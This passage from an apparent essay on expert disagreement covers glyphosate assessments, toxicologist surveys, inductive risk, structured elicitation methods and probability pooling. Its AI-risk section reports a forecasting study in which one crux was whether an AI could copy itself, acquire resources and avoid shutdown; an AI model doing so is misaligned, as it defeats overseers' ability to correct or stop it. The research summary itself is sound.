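The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate has several causes. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

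IARC and EFSA both reached conclusions about hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, so the usual explanation that they answered different questions doesn't reconcile those conclusions. Regulators also consider risk, which is how likely the substance is to cause cancer at the doses people actually encounter. This helps to explain how the EU could keep on sale a product that IARC considers a probable carcinogen.

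IARC included studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA assessed glyphosate itself. IARC considers only publicly available studies, but EFSA also had the unpublished ones that manufacturers submit to regulators. The two bodies also interpreted the same mouse experiments differently. IARC's experts gave weight to tumour rates that rose with the dose. The European assessors relied more on comparing each dosed group with the undosed animals and with control animals from earlier experiments, and they discounted tumours that appeared only at very high doses.

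A joint exercise in which both panels rate the same substance from the same files could separate these causes. I expect some of the disagreement would remain, because the third difference is about how to interpret a result that both panels already had.

New studies have not ended the dispute. In 2018 the Agricultural Health Study, which follows more than 50,000 American pesticide applicators, found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that had worried IARC. A year later Zhang and colleagues combined that study with five others and estimated a 41 per cent higher risk among the most exposed. The European Chemicals Agency declined in 2017 and again in 2022 to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen, and the EU has renewed its approval until December 2033. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported tumours in rats given glyphosate alone, some of them at the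 daily dose that the EU considers acceptable. That result is directly relevant to whether the other ingredients explain the conflict.

Commercial interests have also contributed to the disagreement. In late 2025, a toxicology journal retracted an influential 2000 review that had found glyphosate safe, partly because of evidence that employees of Monsanto, the manufacturer, had helped write it without being named as authors.

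### Interests and outlook among toxicologists

It is hard to tell from one expert's opinion whether an employer has influenced it, but surveys can show whether experts with different employers answer differently. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published the first such survey of toxicologists in 1992, with 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports that toxicologists working for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey with 150 toxicologists in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and 312 in Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

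All three surveys asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. These are the percentages who agreed:

| Survey | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Canada | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Britain | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 |

Industry toxicologists agreed least in all three countries, but the gap between industry and academia was smaller in Canada (16 percentage points) and Britain (10) than in the United States (27). In Canada, about 16 of 38 people in industry agreed, compared with 35 of 60 in academia. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, and the British gap is no more conclusive on its own. The British paper's discussion therefore overstates its results when it describes industry toxicologists as "much more likely" than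 others to reject the inference.

On a second question in the British survey, 51.7 per cent of industry toxicologists agreed that animals' reactions to chemicals reliably predict human reactions in general, compared with 36.9 per cent of academics. Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did in general, but less when a test found cancer, so a general distrust of animal tests can't explain the disagreement about cancer.

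Self-interest would explain why industry toxicologists see less risk from chemicals, but so might knowledge. In the British survey, 85.5 per cent of all the toxicologists thought that cancer studies in animals overestimate human risk because some tumours arise only at high doses. Industry toxicologists do more product testing and may have seen this more often. People who already consider chemicals safe may also be more willing to work for a company that makes them. Women rated nearly every hazard as riskier than men did, and in Britain they made up 38.1 per cent of the academics who replied but only 22.9 per cent of the industry toxicologists. Slovic and colleagues warn that their surveys can't separate these causes. A better test would ask toxicologists to judge a study's methods before they see its result, without telling them who made the chemical.

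The surveys also show how much toxicologists differ when they have identical information. Toxicologists in the Canadian sample all read the same summary of an experiment on male rats exposed to an unnamed chemical. 22.0 per cent saw clear evidence that the chemical caused cancer, 34.7 per cent saw some evidence, 26.7 per cent called the evidence equivocal and 7.3 per cent saw none.

Part of this variation was related to the toxicologists' general outlook. Those who rated hazards such as nuclear power and street drugs as riskier also tended to rate a second unnamed chemical as more toxic. But the correlation was 0.24, so outlook accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

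Removing the interests would therefore leave plenty of disagreement, as Goossens and Cooke argue in *Expert judgement*. Outsiders may also overestimate the role of bias. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues report a survey in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* in which climate experts thought personal and institutional biases influenced their field less than educated non-experts thought they did. The experts were judging their own colleagues, so the survey doesn't show which group was right.

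Incompetence is just as easy to allege, and seniority is a poor guide to competence. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts' probability judgements are often invalid in fields where they have little data and seldom learn how their predictions turned out. In such a field, two eminent experts can disagree because neither has had much chance to learn. Calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the organisers already know, test competence better than a curriculum vitae does.

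### Same probability, opposite verdicts

Experts can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts, because they disagree about which mistake would be worse. Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid weighing this risk. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner said we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

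The argument can be put as a formula. Let $p$ be the probability that a product is harmful, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm (acting against a harmless product) and $C_M$ the cost of a miss (leaving a harmful one alone). If you act, you pay $C_F$ with probability $1-p$. If you don't act, you pay $C_M$ with probability $p$. Acting has the lower expected cost when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, which rearranges to

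$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

An expert's decision threshold is the probability of harm above which they would act. Suppose two experts both think there is a 20 per cent chance that a drug damages the liver. One considers keeping a harmful drug nine times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, and she would withdraw the drug. The other considers the two mistakes equally bad, so his threshold is 50 per cent, and he would keep it. More research on the drug would settle their disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate below 10 per cent or above 50 per cent.

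The formula also shows why opposite verdicts alone are not evidence of different values. Haddad put the risk at 1 in 100 and wanted to keep the chatbot's reply, while Lowe put it at 1 in 10 and wanted to withdraw it. If they both thought a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, they would share a threshold of about 5 per cent and still reach opposite verdicts. The same is true of any shared ratio between 9 and 99. To find out whether their values differ, the company has to ask Haddad what she would do if the risk were 1 in 10. Mercer accepts that figure and wants to amend the reply, an option this simple formula leaves out.

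In 1956, Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they could report the probabilities and leave the decision to somebody else. This is good advice for an evaluation, and one reason to put probability and acceptability on separate lines of the form. But Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that settling on a probability itself means accepting a hypothesis.

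Heather Douglas strengthened that reply in 2000 with an example from toxicology. Pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers in a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and had counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who worries most about missing a danger has a reason to count a tumour on a borderline slide, and one who worries most about needless regulation has a reason not to. Any probability calculated from the data then depends on those choices.

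An expert's values can influence a figure that looks factual, and asking for probabilities separately won't reveal this influence. The organisers can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance how to classify borderline cases, or by having the experts mark them as borderline and calculating the result both ways.

### Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

When two sides hold different causal models, the test is to ask each side what finding would change its mind. Adversarial collaboration is built around that question. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Participants seldom adopt the other side's view. Among the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted,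 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024. The institute recruited eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

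The two sides hardly changed their estimates. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Even that fall had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

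The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while its absence would reassure the concerned group. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

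The groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups gave around a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. These forecasts rested on different causal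 models. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

The disagreement may matter less for decisions than it appears to from the numbers. Someone who thinks that failing to prevent a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions would take precautions if the probability of catastrophe were above a threshold of just under 0.1 per cent, and both groups' estimates exceed that. Some of the sceptics said something similar, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

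The design makes it hard to say what kind of people disagree, because nearly all the sceptics were generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists. Staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants, who therefore may not represent AI specialists in general.

Most of the project's questions will not have answers until 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 short-term questions with known answers from the larger 2022 tournament that preceded it. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, specialists gave a probability of 24.6 per cent to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. For example, superforecasters put the chance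 of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and across all 38 questions they were about equally accurate.

The institute also found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The short-term scores therefore gave no reason to trust either camp more about 2100, even though scoring people on questions with known answers is normally a good test of competence.

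Other forecasts of AI progress have had mixed results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

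In the 2023 project, progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux because participants on both sides expected powerful AI and disagreed about what would follow from it. Rapid progress therefore doesn't show that the concerned group was right about catastrophe.

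## Having experts revise their judgements through structured discussion

Once the company knows roughly why Dr Haddad and Dr Lowe disagree, it can show each of them the other's answers and reasons and ask both to judge again. Jafari and colleagues limited this kind of discussion among their three psychiatrists because they feared the psychiatrists would conform to one another. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on when an expert ought to change their mind, and on whether discussion makes experts' judgements more accurate rather than just more similar.

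### When an equally able colleague disagrees

Philosophers call someone with the same evidence as you and the same ability to assess it an epistemic peer. On the equal weight view, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the example of five people who add a 20 per cent tip to a dinner bill and split it evenly. You work out in your head that each share is 43 dollars, and your friend, just as confident, gets 45. Each of you has been right equally often in past disagreements over the bill, and neither of you is more tired or has drunk more tonight. Christensen argues that you should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

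Adam Elga, who also defends this view, argues against favouring your own judgement. Suppose you are 70 per cent sure you are right whenever you and a peer disagree. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that your peer had made about 70 of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, without having checked any answers. Elga makes an exception for absurd answers. If you calculate 28 dollars for a modest meal and your peer calculates 280, you can trust your own figure, because you would have expected beforehand that anyone who gave such an answer had made a mistake.

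Christensen also gives a medical example, which is closer to a harm judgement. Two doctors examine the same patient, records and literature. The first gives theory A a probability of 65 per cent and theory B 35 per cent. The second reverses the figures, because one doctor cares more about a theory's simplicity and the other about its fit with the data. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't admit that her colleague's reading is just as reasonable and still prescribe that treatment based on her own estimate. She has to find fault with his weighting or move her estimate towards his.

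Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view neglects the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a 30 per cent probability that a drug damages the liver, but two experts both misread it and arrive at 70 and 90 per cent. If they split the difference, they settle on 80 per cent, which the equal weight view counts as reasonable even though the evidence doesn't support it. Kelly argues that experts should weigh both the original evidence and the fact that a capable colleague read it differently. In another of his examples, a mathematician has a valid proof, but every colleague who checks it calls it unsound. She should still become less sure of it, because people who have reasoned well can't always tell that they have.

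Haddad and Lowe can't tell from their disagreement alone which of them has misread the evidence, so both have reason to become less confident. But they also need to return to the evidence, because averaging two misreadings doesn't correct either one. They can't do that if the company only passes numbers between them.

Real experts are seldom peers in the strict sense. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, notes that even specialists who have debated each other for years usually know overlapping but not identical sets of arguments. Haddad and Lowe have treated different patients and can't fully share that experience. King doesn't conclude that experts may ignore one another. Uncertainty about who is better placed to judge is also a reason to be less confident. The practical response is to pool the evidence the experts can share and see how much disagreement remains.

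Experts have less reason to move towards each other's judgements when they disagree over values. In the restaurant, somebody can check the bill, and both diners have a track record. No track record could show that Haddad is right more often than Mercer about how many needless warnings are as bad as one missed suicide. If two experts with decision thresholds of 10 and 50 per cent agree on 30, they have struck a bargain, which may be fair, but neither has corrected a mistake. They can't just suspend judgement either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement notes, somebody still has to choose when the disagreement is over action.

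### Three procedures

The Delphi study, the IDEA protocol and the Sheffield framework (SHELF) all start with experts answering alone. They differ in what happens next.

| | Delphi study | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What experts see after answering** | A summary of the group's answers, with anonymous reasons | Each expert's estimate under a codename, the group average and comments | Each expert's estimate |
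| **When they talk** | Never directly | Between two rounds of private estimates | After one round of private estimates |
| **Who produces the final figure** | The organisers, from the last round of answers | An analyst, by combining the second estimates | The experts together, led by a facilitator |

*Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos, 2020) describes the usual steps of a Delphi study. The organisers draft a questionnaire and refine it with a panel of experts, who then answer it and explain their positions. Everyone receives the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. Experts outside that range have to give arguments for their answers, and the panel answers again, usually for two or three more rounds. This gives experts an incentive to move towards the middle, where they no longer have to justify their answers. Asking everyone for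 reasons would remove that incentive.

Health panels often use Delphi studies to rate statements rather than estimate quantities. They count a statement as agreed when the share of the panel that rates it as important or acceptable passes a cut-off such as 75 per cent. Organisers can also put patients and professionals on separate panels.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps:

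1. Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, so that they consider the extremes before settling on a figure. For quantities, they also state how sure they are that the truth lies between their limits.
2. The experts see a graph of everyone's estimates and discuss it. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure that high or that low. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and nobody has to agree.
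3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates, usually by taking their average.

Because the experts choose their own level of confidence, the analyst has to rescale their ranges before drawing the graph. If $B$ is the best guess, $L$ the lower limit, $C$ the expert's stated confidence and $S$ the level the analyst wants, usually 80 or 90 per cent, the new lower limit is

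$$B - (B - L)\,\frac{S}{C}$$

and the upper limit works the same way. Suppose Lowe is 60 per cent sure that between 4 and 16 people in 100 would put off seeking help, and his best guess is 10. His 80 per cent range then runs from 2 to 18. He can change it in the second round if it doesn't match what he believes.

SHELF puts more weight on agreement. The experts read a shared file of evidence, and each privately gives a range and the values that divide it into equally likely parts. A facilitator turns these into probability curves and leads a discussion. The group then agrees on a single curve that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so the experts don't have to give up their own views. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) report in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that later versions use an average if the group can't agree. Because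 SHELF has no second round of private estimates, nobody can tell afterwards whether an expert was persuaded or merely went along with the group.

Hanea and her co-authors know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol works best. Like Hemming and colleagues, they limit these methods to questions of fact and exclude value judgements. The company could use any of the methods to estimate how likely the reply is to do harm, but not to decide whether that harm is acceptable.

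### Accuracy or only agreement

Suppose Haddad, Lowe and three other psychiatrists estimate how many people in 100 would put off seeking help after the chatbot's reply. They see one another's figures and estimate again. A large comparison of users later puts the true figure at 9.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Haddad | 1 | 3 |
| Psychiatrist 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Psychiatrist 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Psychiatrist 5 | 4 | 4 |
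| Lowe | 10 | 5 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** |
| **Highest minus lowest** | **9** | **2** |
| **Error of the average** | **5** | **5** |

The experts now nearly agree, but their average is as wrong as before. Lowe, whose first estimate was almost right, moved the furthest. Anyone who saw only the second round would probably take 3 to 5 as a safe range, although the true value lies well outside it.

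Three of the five experts have nevertheless become more accurate individually. For estimates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$ and a true value $T$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i - T)^2 = (\bar{x} - T)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individuals. The right side is the squared error of the group's average plus the spread of the estimates. In the first round this is 35 = 25 + 10, and in the second it is 25.4 = 25 + 0.4. If experts converge and their average does not change, their average squared error must fall, even though the group's average is no more accurate. To show that discussion helps a group, a study therefore has to measure the error of the group's combined answer.

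In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and paid them for accuracy. The students estimated quantities such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border, each five times in a row. Some saw none of the others' answers, some saw the group's average and some saw every answer. Seeing other people's answers narrowed the spread of estimates without reducing the group's error, and it made the students more confident. The students exchanged only numbers, so the experiment tested feedback without discussion.

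In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published an experiment in which 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People answered first alone and then in groups of five, which talked and had to agree on an answer. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers. Keeping the groups separate probably helped, because a bad argument that convinced one group couldn't spread to the rest. The contrast with the Zurich experiment suggests that exchanging reasons matters, although the two experiments also differed in their questions and group sizes.

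Neither experiment used experts. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues came closer in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, which used data from a four-year forecasting tournament. Its 150 participants ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts. Working in groups of about ten, they used IDEA to forecast world events, answering 155 questions between them. Most participants' scores improved after discussion, and those who commented and shared more material tended to have better scores.

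These results are weaker evidence than they look. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again, because no comparison group answered twice without a discussion. Accuracy scores were based on squared errors, so convergence between participants' answers would by itself have improved the average score. People who comment a lot may also be better forecasters to begin with. Participants also became more confident after discussion, but more confident people were not reliably more accurate.

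The Good Judgment Project, which won the same tournament, provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams. The teams, whose members exchanged reasons and criticism, were more accurate.

The main evidence on Delphi studies is a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi panels did better than the plain average of independent answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright caution that these results are hard to generalise, because laboratory versions often differ from the original method in how expert the panel is and what feedback it gets. They think a Delphi study run to the ideal specification might do better. There is much less evidence on SHELF. Hanea, Hemming and Nane cite one study with three experts, in which the group's judgement was better than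 all three initial estimates.

Discussion is especially good at exposing simple mistakes. In Hemming and colleagues' example, a group estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count per survey tow on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The group's average estimate was 10.16 before discussion and 0.32 afterwards, and the true figure was 0.14. One participant's very high estimate had caused nearly all of the initial error. Everyone else had estimated 0.50 or less, so taking the median would have removed most of the error without any discussion.

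Taking the median doesn't fix a badly worded question, though. *Improving quantitative expert judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) describes a study in which researchers gave eight groups 14 questions about the reef, including the starfish one. The researchers had asked outside agencies to check the wording, but two questions still turned out to be ambiguous, which seems to have caused much of the variation in the answers. The facilitator clarified both before the second round.

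Experts can also talk at length without agreeing or learning much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics and the concerned specialists argued about AI risk for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates.

The company can test whether discussion helps its own panel by having the psychiatrists estimate the answers to a set of calibration questions, discuss a randomly chosen half, and then answer all of them again. If the group's error shrinks more on the discussed questions than on the others, the discussion helped.

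### How discussion goes wrong

Experts may defer to status. Roussos reports the volcanologist Willy Aspinall's criticism that panellists who know each other's identities often move towards the supposed leading experts rather than the best arguments. Anonymity helps, but Bolger and Wright's *Improving the Delphi process* concludes that some pressure to agree remains even in Delphi studies, and that a panellist's confidence may signal status more than expertise. One sign of deference is that second-round answers cluster around one person's first answer, and the people who moved can't say which argument persuaded them. The risk is greater in meetings. OTexts' *The Delphi method* warns that the loudest person in a meeting can have undue influence.

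A panel can also appear to converge because dissenters have left. In the reef study, 76 people completed the first round and 58 the second, a loss of 24 per cent. The researchers calculated the group averages for both rounds using only people who completed both, so that departures couldn't be mistaken for changes of mind. If Lowe had quit after the first round and the other four had kept their answers, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would have fallen from 9 to 3, but the error of the average would have grown from 5 to 6.5. To detect this, organisers can recalculate the first-round results using only the people who stayed, and check whether those who left had held unusual views.

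Vague wording can hide a disagreement. Haddad and Lowe would probably both endorse the statement "a chatbot should respond to suicidal users with appropriate care", but they would still disagree about the reply to the man who had lost his job. The company can check for this by asking the panel which of ten real replies meet the agreed statement. If the experts sort the replies differently, they have agreed only on the wording.

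Finally, organisers can choose the cut-off for consensus after seeing the results. If 14 of 20 panellists endorse a statement, it passes at 70 per cent and fails at 75, so anyone who knows the count can decide the outcome. Ivan Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies in 2014 and found that 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 64 defined it in advance. Readers can check whether a protocol written before the first round states the cut-off. If none does, they can work out which statements pass at 70, 75 and 80 per cent, provided the organisers have published the endorsement rate for every statement, including the rejected ones.

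## Combining probability estimates and weighting experts

Experts often still give different probabilities after discussing a question, but the person who has to act on their estimates usually wants a single number. Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a new drug causes serious liver damage, and a liver specialist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. Some analysts, such as David Keith, argue that organisers often shouldn't combine such estimates. Organisers who do combine them need a rule, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions.

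### Two ways to average 2 and 50 per cent

The linear pool is the plain average of the probabilities, here 26 per cent. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so 2 per cent is 1 to 49 and 50 per cent is 1 to 1. For two experts, multiply the odds, take the square root, and turn the result back into a probability:

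$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{49}\times\frac{1}{1}} = \frac{1}{7}, \qquad \frac{1/7}{1+1/7} = 12.5\%$$

A regulator who thinks that leaving a harmful drug on sale is four times as bad as withdrawing a safe one should withdraw a drug when the probability that it is harmful is above 20 per cent. She would withdraw this drug if she used the linear pool and leave it on sale if she used the geometric mean.

The linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, is correct when exactly one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. For example, the toxicologist might put the chance of damage at 2 per cent because she thinks the body clears the drug in time, while the specialist puts it at 50 per cent because he thinks a by-product builds up in the liver. If each theory has an even chance of being true, the chance of damage is the average of the two estimates, 26 per cent. *Average probabilities,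 not log odds* defends the plain average for someone who has no idea which of two experts to trust.

The linear pool also limits the damage that one overconfident expert can do. If the toxicologist said one in a million instead of 2 per cent, the linear pool would fall only to 25 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.1 per cent. If she said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the specialist thought. This is a serious drawback of the geometric mean for judging harm, because an expert who is wrongly certain that something is safe can override another's warning.

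But sometimes the expert with the extreme figure has information the others lack. Suppose an outsider gives a 10 per cent chance of harm, and a colleague who has seen the trial data gives 1 in 1,000. The linear pool is about 5 per cent, and would barely change if the colleague had said 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean would fall from 1.04 to 0.33 per cent, so it reflects the difference.

The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the organisers pool the estimates before or after applying new evidence. Suppose a laboratory result is seven times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it is safe, and both experts accept that figure. By Bayes' rule they multiply their odds by seven, which raises the toxicologist's estimate to 12.5 per cent and the specialist's to 87.5 per cent. Both pooling rules then give 50 per cent. If the organisers pool the original estimates first and then apply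 the laboratory result, the geometric mean still gives 50 per cent, but the linear pool gives 71 per cent.

Splitting a harm into kinds on a form does not change the total probability given by the linear pool, but it can change the total given by the geometric mean. Suppose the form asks separately about fatal and non-fatal liver damage. The toxicologist gives 1 per cent to each, and the specialist gives 1 per cent to fatal damage and 49 per cent to non-fatal. The linear pool gives a total of 26 per cent, the same as if the form had asked about liver damage as a single harm. The geometric mean over the three outcomes (fatal damage, non-fatal damage and none) gives a total of 10.3 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the single question.

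Forecasting records slightly favour the geometric mean. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several rules on forecasts by some 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of the odds beat the linear pool and the median, and it did better when they moved the result further from 50 per cent, which corrects for forecasters who are too cautious. On about 850 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error was 0.130 for the geometric mean and 0.138 for the linear pool, and moving the result further from 50 per cent did not help. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule, reducing the linear pool's error to 0.122. All these questions had answers within a few years, and few of the forecasters were specialists, so the results may not carry over to experts judging a rare harm.

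The reason the experts disagree is a better guide to which rule to use. The linear pool fits when they hold rival theories and only one can be true, while the geometric mean fits when they have different pieces of evidence and each is well calibrated. Organisers who can't tell why the experts disagree should calculate both, because the choice matters only when the decision threshold lies between the two results. The three judges of the chatbot's reply gave estimates of 1, 10 and 10 in 100, so the linear pool is 7 in 100 and the geometric mean is just under 5 in 100.

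### Why averaging ranges misleads

When the answer is a quantity, such as the number of people a product will injure, organisers usually ask experts for a range as well as a best guess. Averaging the ends of these ranges is the obvious way to combine them, but it can produce a range that every expert thinks is unlikely to contain the true value. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a combined 90 per cent range of 5 to 6. Yet each expert thinks there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the true value lies between 5 and 6, because each leaves only a 5 per cent chance on either side of their own range.

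The remedy is to average the probabilities the experts give to each possible value. The combined distribution then has one peak between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 11, and its 90 per cent range runs from about 0 to about 11. The range is wide because the experts disagree, and the person using it ought to know about that disagreement.

Averaged ranges also perform badly in real studies. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report a test of these ranges on 33 expert panels that had answered questions with known answers. For 18 panels, the averaged ranges fitted the true answers so poorly that they failed a standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level. Accurate ranges would fail that test for about two of the 33 panels.

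Analysts who use the IDEA protocol usually average the ends of the experts' ranges. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) compared this method with averaging the probabilities, using estimates from the eight groups who had answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. In the typical group, the combined 90 per cent ranges contained the truth 77 per cent of the time when the researchers averaged the ends, and 85 per cent when they averaged the probabilities. With 13 questions, that is a difference of about one question per group.

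Averaging best guesses has a similar problem. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016. The average of their medians was 533, but the true number was 200. The median of the experts' combined distributions came close to 200. As with the starfish estimates, a few very high guesses can drag up an average but hardly move a median. Because the equally weighted distribution also did well, the example supports collecting ranges and combining them properly, but not giving some experts more weight than others.

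### How an outsider can tell which expert to trust

An organiser who wants to give one expert more weight usually knows less about the subject than either of them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- whether further experts agree with one of them
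- what people qualified to assess experts think of each, including the degrees and licences they have awarded
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record.

Novices have difficulty using arguments to decide which expert to believe. An organiser may not be able to check a claim about liver enzymes, but she can notice that the specialist has answered every objection and the toxicologist has ignored them. However, a skilled debater can seem to have answered every objection and still be wrong.

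Reputation is a poor guide to who gives good estimates. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels by Mark Burgman and colleagues, in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them has also produced inaccurate results. Evidence that an expert has an interest in the outcome can be a reason to give them less weight, but the surveys of toxicologists show that it is hard to tell an employer's influence from knowledge gained on the job.

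A track record is the most useful evidence on Goldman's list because a novice can check it without understanding the field. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether one happens on the predicted day. Experts on a new drug or a new kind of software seldom have such a record.

### Why counting heads can fail

Anyone can count the experts who agree with a claim, but Goldman argues that further experts add no evidence if they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, like followers who believe whatever their guru tells them. Experts are rarely so passive, but they train in the same departments and read the same studies, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

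If $n$ equally accurate experts make errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent experts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

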